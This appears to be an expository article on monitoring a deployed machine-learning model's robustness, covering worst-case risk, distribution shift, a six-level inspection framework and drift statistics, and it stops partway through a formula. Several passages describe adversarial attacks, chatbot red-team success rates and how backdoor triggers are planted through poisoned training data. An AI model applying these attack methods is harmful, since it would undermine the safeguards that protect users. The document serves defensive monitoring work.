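# Passive and active monitoring of a deployed AI model's robustness

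## What it means for a deployed model to lose robustness

Robustness monitoring means checking whether a machine-learning model already in use still behaves acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. A model can pass every test before release and become unreliable later because users start sending it different material, its owner updates it or the software around it, or someone finds a new way to fool it. Passive monitoring measures the data and the model's behaviour on inputs it receives in normal use or on a fixed reference set. Active monitoring creates new test inputs, by altering existing ones or simulating an attack, and runs the deployed model on them. The deployed model includes the trained model and the software and hardware that run it, so adding a content filter counts as a change to the deployed model.

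Robustness can be measured only against a specified requirement. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define it as a system's ability to keep up specified acceptable behaviour while its inputs or operating conditions change. For example, an image classifier might be required to keep some minimum accuracy when random noise of a stated severity is added to its pictures. Passing that test doesn't show how the classifier handles fog, blur or pictures that someone has altered on purpose. Owotogbe and colleagues also point out that robustness evidence can go out of date after deployment. With a little notation, we can say which part of the evidence has gone out of date.

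### Risk and the worst case

A model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$, say a photograph or a message, into an output $f(x)$. A loss function $\ell$ scores how bad that output is, given the correct answer $y$. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's risk is its expected loss on a given distribution $P$ of inputs and correct answers:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

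With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate. Nobody can average the loss over the whole distribution, so people estimate the risk by averaging over a sample. Statisticians call this estimate the empirical risk. The same definitions apply to chatbots once someone decides what counts as a failure. For example, the loss might be 1 for any reply that explains how to make a poison, and 0 otherwise.

A claim that a model performs reliably can mean at least three things, which *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) distinguishes. It can mean that the model performs well on average on data from the distribution the developer trained and tested on. It can mean that the model performs well on shifted data, where the inputs come from a different distribution because the world has changed or the sensors are noisy. Or it can mean that the model performs well in the worst case, where an imagined adversary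 picks the most damaging change from a set of plausible ones.

The standard formula for the worst case comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They attach to each input a set of allowed perturbations, meaning changes that should leave the correct answer as it was. With a subscript $t$ for time, the worst-case risk is

$$W_t = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\Big[\max_{\delta\in D_t}\ \ell\big(f_t(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

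$W_t$ is the average loss over the inputs when each input gets the perturbation $\delta$ in the set $D_t$ that causes the highest loss. For images, $x+\delta$ is literal addition to the pixel values, while for text it stands for a rewording or an insertion. Since $D_t$ includes the option of leaving the input alone, $W_t$ can never be lower than the ordinary risk $R_t$.

A model's error rate can be much higher on deliberately altered inputs than on ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in the standard way, and it classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They then altered the test images with a single-step attack, which changes each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. The changes were limited to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy fell to 6.4%.

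A model can have a lower error rate than another on unmodified inputs but a higher worst-case error rate when inputs can be shifted slightly. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with points on a line. The correct answer alternates between positive and negative from one interval to the next, and each interval is as wide as the largest permitted shift. A classifier that has learned the intervals perfectly makes no errors on the original points, but a permitted shift can move any point into the next interval, so its worst-case error rate is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error rate of 50%, whether or not the points are shifted.

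### The data, the model and the perturbations

The formula has three parts with a time subscript, and each can change while the others stand still.

One named type of change in the data distribution $P_t$ is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program that learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs and is then given only cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the program's training data included no cartoons.

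Label shift is a change in how common each correct answer is, while the inputs belonging to each answer look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model trained in August to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have it. By January the model is flagging 5% of patients, because more people have pneumonia, though it looks the same on an X-ray. The true rate may well be above 5%, since a model trained when the disease was rare tends to predict "no pneumonia" in uncertain cases.

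Concept drift is a change in which answer is correct for a given input. A program that labels photographs of clothes as fashionable or unfashionable will encounter it every few years, even if the photographs never change. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that might once have been labeled bacterial pneumonia and, after 2020, COVID-19 pneumonia.

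Real changes seldom fit one type of shift. In an epidemic, the number of sick people rises, and mutations or partly effective vaccines may also change the symptoms, which breaks the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use that example to argue that the useful distinction is between harmful shifts, which raise risk by more than an agreed amount, and benign ones, which do not. Knowing the type of shift still helps an engineer decide what to check. If every picture labeled "cat" were relabeled "dog" and the pictures stayed the same, checking the pictures alone would not reveal the change.

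The model as served, $f_t$, changes whenever somebody retrains it, and it can also change without retraining. *More Is Never Less* (2026) studies malware detectors that learn from new samples every month. Its experiments attack each month's version because any update may alter the detector's robustness. Owners of applications built on language models also revise prompts, add tools and replace the documents that the model looks things up in. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a defence which works at deployment may weaken after any such change. Updates do not always improve robustness. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the failure the attacker wants. The rate was 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against the later Fable 5,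 and 8.19% at the next point release, a minor update.

The remaining term, $D_t$, is the set of perturbations that attackers or the world could apply to the inputs that arrive, which $P_t$ describes. For attacks, this set follows from a threat model, which states what an attacker knows and can change. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested the effect of enlarging the set. It used two methods to harden malware detectors against an attacker with a restricted list of techniques, then gave the attacker the missing techniques in steps, each a tenth of the full list. Detectors hardened with either method became less robust as the list grew, though one method's detectors remained more robust than the other's throughout.

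### When a change counts as degradation

To call a model worse, one needs something to compare it with. The baseline is the value of a metric at release or in another reference period. The tolerance, $\tau$, is the amount of worsening that the operator has agreed in advance to accept. A model has degraded when its ordinary or its worst-case risk exceeds the baseline by more than the tolerance:

$$R_t > R_0 + \tau \qquad\text{or}\qquad W_t > W_0 + \tau$$

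The tolerance for $W$ can differ from the tolerance for $R$. Podkopaev and Ramdas use the inequality for ordinary risk, and they also allow a relative version, in which risk may grow by a fixed fraction of the baseline. Absolute and relative tolerances can give very different thresholds. A spam filter that initially errs on 1% of messages would count as degraded above a 6% error rate under an absolute tolerance of five percentage points, but above 1.1% under a relative tolerance of 10%.

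Another choice is whether to measure current risk or average risk since release. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the average. Suppose a model errs 5% of the time for 90 days and 16% thereafter, and a rise of more than five points counts as degradation. By current risk, the model has degraded on day 91, but its average since release does not pass 10% until 75 days later. The average is easier to estimate, but it responds slowly because it includes all the earlier data. Telling a real rise from chance variation in the sample is a separate, statistical problem.

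The definition looks innocent. Some awkward cases show what it commits an operator to.

A new attack can raise a frozen model's *measured* worst-case risk without changing its actual worst-case risk. This happened to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The opponent could only make legal moves and lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into blunders. (A Go opponent does not alter a given input, so $D_t$ here has to mean the legal moves that can lead to a position.) Neither the network nor the rules of Go had changed, so KataGo was just as vulnerable before the attack was found.

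A stronger attack can lower a model's measured accuracy even when the model has not changed. Mądry and colleagues attacked one fixed image classifier, with the same limit on pixel changes throughout. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. An attack may miss the most damaging perturbation, so the error it causes is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. Baselines measured at release therefore tend to overstate the model's robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that other researchers soon refuted most papers proposing defences. A monitoring team can correct the baseline by keeping a copy of the release version and running the new attack on it too, before comparing the deployed model with it.

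Two things would change the verdict. First, the attack might depend on something that attackers could not do before, as in the *REPLICANT* experiments. Then $D_t$ has grown, and worst-case risk may actually have risen. Second, people might start using the attack on the live service. Attacked inputs then become part of $P_t$, and if there are enough of them, ordinary risk exceeds the tolerance too. This counts as degradation even though the model has had the weakness from the start.

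When the data shift in a way that makes the task easier, ordinary risk falls, so by that measure the model has not degraded. Podkopaev and Ramdas count these shifts as benign, and *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, treats an alert about such a shift as a false alarm. But the model has not improved either. For example, a classifier that errs on 2% of easy inputs and 20% of hard ones has a risk of 11% if half its inputs are easy. If the easy share rises to 90%, its risk drops to 3.8%, even though it still errs on 20% of hard inputs.

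Easier traffic can also hide damage from an update. If an update doubled this classifier's error on hard inputs to 40%, its overall risk under the easier mix would be 5.8%, still well below the baseline. Because risk depends on both the model and the input distribution, measuring the update's effect requires keeping the distribution fixed, for instance by running both versions on the same reference set. An easier mix also does not guarantee that worst-case risk has fallen along with average risk.

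The last case is a model that loses ordinary accuracy while its attack success rate stays level. Whether the model is still equally robust depends on how one counts attacks. *More Is Never Less* divides the number of successful evasions by the number of malicious programs that the detector caught before the attacker modified them. That is sensible, since an attacker doesn't need to modify a program that the detector already misses, but it leaves the detector's ordinary errors out of the rate.

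A result from Zhang, Xing and colleagues puts them back. Worst-case error equals ordinary error plus what they call boundary error, the share of inputs that the model gets right but that a permitted perturbation can tip over. If $a$ is the success rate of the strongest possible attack on correctly handled inputs, then

$$W = R + (1-R)\,a$$

Let $a$ stay at 20% while ordinary error rises from 5% to 15%. Worst-case error goes from 24% to 32%. The model has degraded on both measures, and with a tolerance of five points it has degraded on both by more than the tolerance, while the attack success rate has not moved. (The boundary error actually went down, from 19% to 17%, because fewer correct answers were left to overturn.)

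Chatbots raise a similar difficulty, because a model that refuses to answer gives an attacker less to work with. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator, and changes in the rate are even harder to interpret. In the *Red-Team Study*, one search-based attack succeeded 8.75% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 also answered 76.4% of matched adversarial prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. Controlling for that difference brings the success rates to 12.1% and 9.7%, so the raw rates overstate the loss of robustness.

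### Why live traffic does not show the worst case

An operator who could check every answer on live traffic would know $R_t$ very well but would still need simulated attacks. $R_t$ weights each input by how often it occurs and takes no maximum over perturbations, so it can miss the most damaging perturbation if that perturbation has not occurred yet. For example, KataGo's record in ordinary games would have looked superb before anyone found the strategy that beats it.

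Even when attacks occur, they can have little effect on the average error rate. Suppose a model errs on 1% of normal inputs and 90% of attacked ones, and one input in 100,000 is attacked. The attacks then raise the overall error rate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, which is smaller than any sensible tolerance.

The same is true of rare failures that occur without a deliberate attacker. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. If one query in a million draws a dangerous reply, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of catching one. A billion live queries would produce about a thousand such replies, but these would raise the overall failure rate by only 0.0001 of a percentage point, too little to notice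 in the average.

Ordinary error can also move in the opposite direction to worst-case error. If an operator replaced the striped classifier described above with the one that always answers "positive", live error would rise from 0 to 50% while worst-case error would halve. Real models show a milder version of this trade-off. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark of defences for image classifiers, found that every model with high robustness to small pixel changes was noticeably less accurate on clean images than models with standard training.

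For these reasons, active monitoring has to search for the maximum inside the expectation. It cannot replace passive monitoring, because attacks on last year's inputs will not reveal that users now send something else. It also never quite reaches the maximum, because a stronger attack may still exist when one fails. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack itself by building a version of the model that is vulnerable by design and checking whether the attack can break it.

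## The AI maintenance framework and the line between passive and active monitoring

In January 2023, Chen and Das of IBM Research combined passive and active monitoring in one maintenance routine for AI models. This was the first full statement of the idea. Technology Networks' *Cars Require Regular Inspection, Why Should AI Models Be Any Different?* had compared AI models to cars in 2022. That September, Chen (2022) said in a talk, *AI Model Inspector*, that the long-term aim was to make robustness inspection as standard and easy for AI models as it is for cars.

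### Three inspections and a repair loop

Chen and Das describe a model's life as a cycle of data collection, training and deployment, with an inspection at each transition. Data sanitization takes place between data collection and training, when developers delete bad samples and correct wrong labels. Performance validation takes place between training and deployment, and looks for a gap between the model's performance in training and how it will perform in use. Continuous monitoring covers the deployed model and produces a notice when performance drops significantly or something anomalous happens. The developers then collect new data or update the model, and the cycle starts again.

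Software engineers follow much the same cycle under the name machine learning operations, or MLOps. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024) describes it as running from data collection through training, testing and deployment to monitoring and retraining. Chen and Das put more weight on looking for failures that have not happened yet. This matters because some weaknesses, such as backdoors, don't show up in the model's accuracy on ordinary data. An attacker creates a backdoor by slipping altered samples into the training data, so that the model gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

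The framework's "AI model inspector" is a pipeline with a detection stage and a mitigation stage. Detection starts with questions to the operator, such as what data the model was trained on, how it is deployed and how much outsiders know about it. The answers determine which tests to run. Some are passive evaluations on representative datasets, and others are active probes, which generate new inputs during testing to find failures. In the mitigation stage, engineers retrain the model or replace a faulty component, then put the model through the same checklist again. For backdoors, Chen and Das pair an existing detector, which can work with a single clean example per class, with an existing repair method that removes the backdoor through further training.

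Using the same checklist before and after a repair makes the results comparable, but a repair can also cause failures that the checklist doesn't cover. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody et al., 2023) points out that a revised model with higher accuracy may still get inputs wrong that its predecessor got right. It also cites a study of repairs to neural-network software in which more than 25% of bug fixes introduced at least one new bug. So the checklist should include tests that the old model passed as well as those it failed.

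### Six levels of robustness

Chen and Das also propose a scale, modelled on the six levels of driving automation for cars.

| Level | What the model has to withstand |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in particular: standard training, with no steps taken for robustness |
| 1 | Natural shifts in the data, such as traffic signs against different skies |
| 2 | The worst case for one risk, such as inputs that an attacker has altered |
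| 3 | Several selected risks, such as altered inputs and common image corruptions |
| 4 | All known risks |
| 5 | Risks that matter to people, with new kinds of robustness added automatically |

They argue that a static test on a representative dataset can probably show whether a model has reached level 1. They say that from level 2 upward, testers also have to intervene, for instance by probing the model for failures.

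The claim about level 2 makes sense because any attack gives only a lower bound on worst-case risk, and stored attacks can give a looser bound after an update. Perturbations found against last year's version may be harmless to a retrained version with different weaknesses. Stored attacks can therefore reveal high worst-case risk but can't rule it out.

An alternative to probing is to prove mathematically that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer. But Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* that such verification methods usually fail for networks with more than 1,000 neurons, which is tiny by current standards.

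The claim about level 1 depends heavily on the dataset of shifted inputs being representative. Before release, that dataset is a guess about what the model will encounter. A traffic-sign classifier might pass under every sky condition in the test set and then be used in a snowstorm, which the set didn't include. Someone has to keep comparing the dataset with live inputs, so even level 1 requires passive monitoring after release.

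The scale has problems as a way of tracking one model over time. Level 4 covers all *known* risks, so a model can lose level 4 when a new attack is published, even if the model hasn't changed. A model also need not meet the levels in order. A classifier could withstand small pixel changes, as level 2 requires, and still fail on the shifted data of level 1. A separate result for each risk would be more useful to an operator than one number.

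### Where the line runs

Monitoring is active when someone creates new test inputs for the current round. Monitoring with live traffic or a fixed reference set is passive. Chen and Das similarly distinguish representative datasets from newly generated instances, but the definition here also counts live traffic as passive. Some cases are harder to classify than these definitions suggest.

Suppose an engineer adds fog and blur to 10,000 photographs at release, stores them, and runs the classifier on them every month. Making the images was active work, but replaying them is passive because the set is fixed. Since the images stay the same, a drop in accuracy must come from the model or the software and hardware around it. The replay cannot detect a change in the kind of photographs users send, or a failure on a corruption missing from the set. If the engineer instead adds fog to this month's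 photographs, or searches for the density of fog that causes the most errors, the monitoring becomes active.

Rerunning the same fixed prompts on a chatbot every day is also passive monitoring, even though no user sent them. *Active, Passive and Hybrid* (Morton, 2016), a memo on measuring internet traffic, defines a method as active if it generates its own stream of packets. By that definition, the daily prompts would be active. The memo also has a hybrid category for mixed methods, and a draft replacement, *Active, Passive, and Hybrid Metrics and Methods* (Fioccola, 2026), keeps all three categories. For robustness, whether a test generates its own inputs matters less than whether it can reveal a weakness that nobody has stored an input for. A fixed prompt may get a new answer, since chatbots choose their words partly at random, but it cannot reveal a weakness to a different prompt.

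The hardest case to classify is a monitor that looks for two nearly identical user inputs with different answers. Gupta and colleagues built one, called Clemont. It stores past inputs and outputs, and for each new input $x$ it searches for earlier inputs $x'$ such that

$$d_X(x,x')\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad d_Z\big(f(x),f(x')\big)>\delta.$$

Here $d_X$ is the distance between inputs, $d_Z$ is the distance between outputs, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are preset limits. When the search finds a match, a person can review the conflicting pair. This is passive monitoring because nobody made either input for the test, even though one is in effect a small perturbation of the other, as in active monitoring.

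Gupta and colleagues ran the method on networks with more than 350 million parameters, and each check took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. They found many conflicting pairs even in models trained to be robust.

A single pair of similar inputs with conflicting outputs proves that a model does not treat all similar inputs similarly. Finding no such pairs in the record is much weaker evidence that it does, because the inputs that would expose the problem may not have arrived. A conflict is not always an error, since two loan applicants with almost the same income may fall on opposite sides of a legitimate cut-off.

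To detect degradation, an operator would do better to track the share of close pairs that conflict, and compare it with a baseline, than to count conflicts, because the count depends on traffic. A set of $n$ inputs contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 inputs and about 50 million for 10,000, so the number of conflicts can rise steeply while the model stays the same.

Other authors use "active" differently. *Into the Unknown* (2020), which has "active monitoring" in its subtitle, describes a monitor that reads the output of one layer of a neural network and gives a warning when the pattern looks unfamiliar. The monitor then requests the correct label from an authority, and the labeled input may later be used for retraining. The active step is requesting the label. The inputs come from the ordinary stream, so the monitoring is passive by the definition used here.

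### Audits and filters

An audit judges whether the evidence supports a claim about a system, and monitoring results can be part of that evidence. A one-off audit gives only one set of measurements, but detecting degradation takes at least two, because degradation is a change from a baseline. *Position* (2025), which argues for continuous stress-testing of AI systems, lists "We passed *the* robustness test!" among its warning signs of a fragile system.

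*More Is Never Less* repeatedly tests malware detectors with active monitoring, subjecting them to five attacks in each of 30 monthly test periods from July 2022 to December 2024. One experiment keeps the attackers' modified programs out of the training data, so that the attacks measure each month's detector without affecting the next one. Another allows the modified programs into the training data, as could happen in real use if an analyst selected them for labeling.

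Chen and Das's other case study is a filter, which decides what to do with a single input. In natural speech, each moment of sound depends on the moments before it, and a detector can use that dependence to pick out recordings that an attacker has altered. One flagged recording doesn't show that the speech recogniser has become worse, but the flags become monitoring data once someone tracks them over time. If the flagged share rises from 1% to 3%, either the traffic or the filter has probably changed, and somebody should check whether errors have risen as well. The filter is part of the deployed model, so it can degrade too.

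### How far the car analogy holds

Chen and Das ask why AI should be different from cars, which need regular inspection and constant monitoring. One difference is that cars wear out, while a deployed model's weights stay the same unless somebody changes them. Chen and Das acknowledge that the parameters are frozen during deployment. They attribute later degradation to natural shifts in the data and to attacks, and add that a model can be "fixed but broken again later", which they liken to fatigue in car parts.

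In *Planning for AI Sustainment*, Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024), US Army officers who study the cost of maintaining military AI, explain more specifically how a model can fail without physically wearing out. A vision model that recognises vehicles may fail when a unit moves from the countryside into a city, because the backgrounds differ from those in its training data. New sensors can also cause failures, and adversaries may try to fool the model. We would add updates to the model and the software around it as further possible causes.

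These changes follow a different timetable from wear. Brake pads get thinner with mileage, so a mechanic can predict roughly when they will need replacing, but the vision model might work for a year and then fail on the day the unit moves. Cruickshank and Kohtz think the unit could move several times in a single operation. An annual inspection would be close to useless there, and it makes more sense to test whenever the surroundings change. Some drift is gradual, and a regular schedule suits it better.

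Other failures are more like design faults than wear. KataGo's weakness was there before anyone found it, and every copy of that network had it. The closest equivalent for cars is a recall, a comparison that Technology Networks also used for serious AI failures. But because the copies are identical, a test of one covers all the others, provided that they run in the same way, whereas a mechanic has to look at each car.

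The analogy is weakest for repair. A mechanic can change a tyre without affecting the brakes, but retraining can alter every weight in a network, and so change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the fault. Re-assessment after a repair therefore matters even more for models than for cars. Models also face attackers who can learn what the inspection covers and try something else, whereas road hazards don't adapt to inspections.

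### What the framework leaves open

Chen and Das want developers to act on "significant performance degradation", but they don't say how large a drop counts as significant. They call for continuous use of the inspector without saying how often to run each test, or how many samples are needed to distinguish a real decline from chance. They also report no trial in which a deployed model goes through the full cycle of detection, repair and re-assessment.

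Later work fills some of these gaps. Chandrasekaran and colleagues discuss the framework and its six levels, and contrast it with current practice, in which engineers mostly wait for someone to report a problem. They recommend periodic checks but give no interval or threshold. They do explain that any threshold involves a trade-off, because methods tuned to detect drift quickly tend to raise more false alarms.

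On timing, Cruickshank and Kohtz go further. They recommend monitoring a model whenever it is in use, and they report that retraining may be necessary anywhere from daily to yearly, depending on how fast the data change. They also give a formula for the cost:

$$C=\sum_{m}\sum_{i} s_{m,i}\sum_{t} h_{m,i,t}$$

Here $s_{m,i}$ is the hourly cost of doing task $i$ on model $m$, and $h_{m,i,t}$ is the number of hours the task takes on occasion $t$. Suppose retraining one model takes a technician four hours at $60 an hour. Retraining monthly would cost $2,880 a year, and retraining daily would cost $87,600. The formula makes schedules easy to compare, but it leaves out the cost of a missed failure, so it can't be used to determine which schedule is best. Owotogbe and colleagues, citing Chen and Das, want each audit to include its own intervals and triggers for reassessment.

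Researchers have given more attention to the statistics. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) treats detecting covariate shift, label shift and concept drift as hypothesis testing. Chen (2025), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, takes a similar approach to safety checks. The tester computes a statistic from the data, compares it with a threshold, and can set the threshold to give an acceptable false positive rate. Most of Chen's examples test one input or output at a time, such as checking whether a prompt is an attempt to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

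One of Chen's tests does concern degradation, because it checks whether an update has damaged a language model's safety training. Chen describes a method by Hsu and colleagues that subtracts the weights before safety training, $\theta_b$, from the weights after it, $\theta_a$. The difference, $V=\theta_a-\theta_b$, represents what the safety training changed. Before an engineer applies a new update $\Delta\theta$, the method compares it with $V$ in each layer of the network. If the two are similar enough, the method leaves the update unchanged. Otherwise it projects the update onto $V$, which keeps only the part along the direction of the safety training. This is a definite rule for one step in the cycle, though someone still has to choose the similarity threshold. The method also requires both sets of weights, which customers of a hosted model normally don't have.

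Nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole framework. Researchers could run one by planting known faults in a deployed model, such as a backdoor or a bad update, and recording how many the inspection finds, how long it takes, and how often repairs break something else.

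## Passive monitoring of the data

Passive monitoring usually starts with the data, because inputs arrive immediately while the correct answers may take months. A bank that lends to 100 people with a predicted default rate of 5% has to wait a year to check whether about five of them defaulted. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain why banks compare today's borrowers with the borrowers whose records were used to build the model. If the two groups differ, the bank has reason to doubt the model's predictions before any outcomes come in.

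### Comparing two windows

Most detectors compare recent inputs with a reference window of inputs from a period when the model worked acceptably. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) breaks the comparison into four steps. The detector selects the recent inputs, reduces each input to a summary, computes a statistic for the distance between the two sets of summaries, and raises an alert if the statistic passes a threshold. The summary can be a single feature, such as a borrower's income. For an image or a message, it is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces so that similar inputs get similar lists.

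The reference window can stay fixed or slide just behind the recent one. A sliding reference can miss slow changes. If borrowers' average income rises by 0.5% a month, each month looks much like the one before, although the total rise after two years is about 13%. A fixed reference would reveal that rise, and it can also serve as the baseline. But the difference between a fixed reference and recent data also includes every harmless change accumulated since release.

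A larger window makes a detector less sensitive to noise but delays detection. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) found that none of the papers it reviewed explained how to choose a window that represents a stable period. Users have to rely on experience or guess.

### The population stability index

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares one feature at a time. An analyst sorts the feature's values into $B$ bins and records the share of inputs in each bin at baseline, $b_j$, and now, $c_j$. Then

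$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{B}(c_j-b_j)\,\ln\frac{c_j}{b_j}$$

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose a bank divided its borrowers into four income bands, from lowest to highest, with 25% in each at baseline. The shares are now 40, 30, 20 and 10%.

| Band | Baseline | Now | Difference | Log of ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
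| 1 | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |

The products add up to 0.228. Bands 1 and 4 both changed by 15 percentage points, but band 4 contributes almost twice as much because it lost more than half its share.

By custom, an index below 0.10 calls for no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. The bank in this example should therefore investigate. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis, who gave them in an example without stating a statistical hypothesis. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use them without considering the rates of false alarms and missed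 changes.

The same cut-offs apply however many borrowers there are, which makes little sense. If the population hasn't changed and the sample has $n$ borrowers in $B$ bins, $n$ times the index approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, so the index averages about $(B-1)/n$. With ten bins and 50 borrowers that is 0.18, high enough that a typical sample from an unchanged population would be flagged for investigation. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million such samples, and 23.6% of them reached 0.25. With 100 borrowers, fewer than 1% did.

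For the four income bands, an index of 0.23 from 20 borrowers could easily be due to chance, because a value at least that high would occur about one time in five even if nothing had changed. The same index from 1,000 borrowers would be overwhelming evidence of a change.

Potgieter and colleagues also object that the index misses real changes in large samples. When they simulated a moderate shift, with a true index of 0.1, samples of 500 borrowers almost never reached 0.25. But a large sample should give a value near 0.1 in that case. A more serious problem is that neither cut-off is tied to any particular rise in the model's errors, so the bank can't tell from a more precise index whether the model still works.

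Empty bins are a separate problem because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Potgieter and colleagues' version of the formula leaves them out. Suppose the top income band disappears and the other three now hold a third of borrowers each. The index is then only 0.07, low enough that no action is needed, even though the missing band held a quarter of the original borrowers. Replacing the zero with 0.01% gives an index of about 2. An analyst should therefore check for empty bins before reading the index.

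### Single features, images and text

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic also compares one feature at a time, but it needs no bins. It suits continuous features such as income or temperature. For every value $z$, the analyst finds the share of inputs at or below $z$ in each window, $F_0(z)$ for the reference and $F_t(z)$ for recent inputs. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D=\max_z\,|F_0(z)-F_t(z)|$$

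At the upper edges of the first three income bands, the cumulative shares were 25, 50 and 75% at baseline and are now 40, 70 and 90%, so the largest gap at these edges is 20 points. Unlike the stability index, the statistic depends on the order of the values. If the current shares were 40, 10, 30 and 20%, the index would still be 0.23, but the largest gap at these edges would fall to 15 points.

When the data has many features, an analyst can run one test per feature and apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features, so an overall rate of 5% becomes about 0.006% per pixel. Separate tests can still miss a change in how features relate. For example, high earners might start carrying the large debts that low earners used to carry, while the overall distributions of income and debt stay the same.

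Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the features together. It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used a common one, $k(x,x')=e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\sigma}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. They set the scale $\sigma$ to the median distance between inputs. With $m$ reference inputs $x_i$ and $n$ recent inputs $x'_j$, the estimate of the squared discrepancy is

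$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x'_j)$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity between inputs within the reference window, plus the average similarity within the recent window, minus twice the average similarity between the windows. If both windows come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the average is 0.6 within each window but 0.5 between them, the result is 0.2. To test whether 0.2 could be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the inputs between the windows many times, recalculates the result each time, and counts how often it is at least 0.2.

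Maximum mean discrepancy works better on embeddings of images and text than on the raw data. As Cobb and Van Looveren explain, the distance between two images' pixel values says little about whether they have similar content. Embeddings make distances more meaningful, but they discard information. A network trained to recognise animals might ignore brightness, in which case its embeddings would not reveal a failing camera. Computing the discrepancy is also slow on large samples, because two windows of 10,000 inputs have 100 million pairs between them.

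A classifier two-sample test does not require the analyst to choose a measure of similarity. The analyst labels each input "reference" or "recent", trains a new classifier on half of them to tell the two apart, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two windows have the same distribution and size, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 200 held-out inputs, accuracy above roughly 56% would be significant at the 5% level, and with 2,000 the threshold would be about 52%.

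*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) called this approach simple but relatively unexplored. It works on images, text or tables, as long as a suitable classifier exists. It can also rank recent inputs by how confidently the classifier identifies them as recent, so an engineer knows which to inspect first. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) says that the test can't use the whole sample to compute its statistic, which makes it poorly suited to small datasets, and that counting right and wrong classifications limits its power to detect a change.

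### Comparing the model's outputs

An operator can also apply these tests to the deployed model's outputs. Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift detection, because it requires no access to the model's internal workings. They designed it for label shift, where only the mix of correct answers changes. The model then gives each output $\hat y$ at the same rate as before for a given correct answer $y$, so

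$$P_t(\hat y)=\sum_y P_0(\hat y\mid y)\,P_t(y)$$

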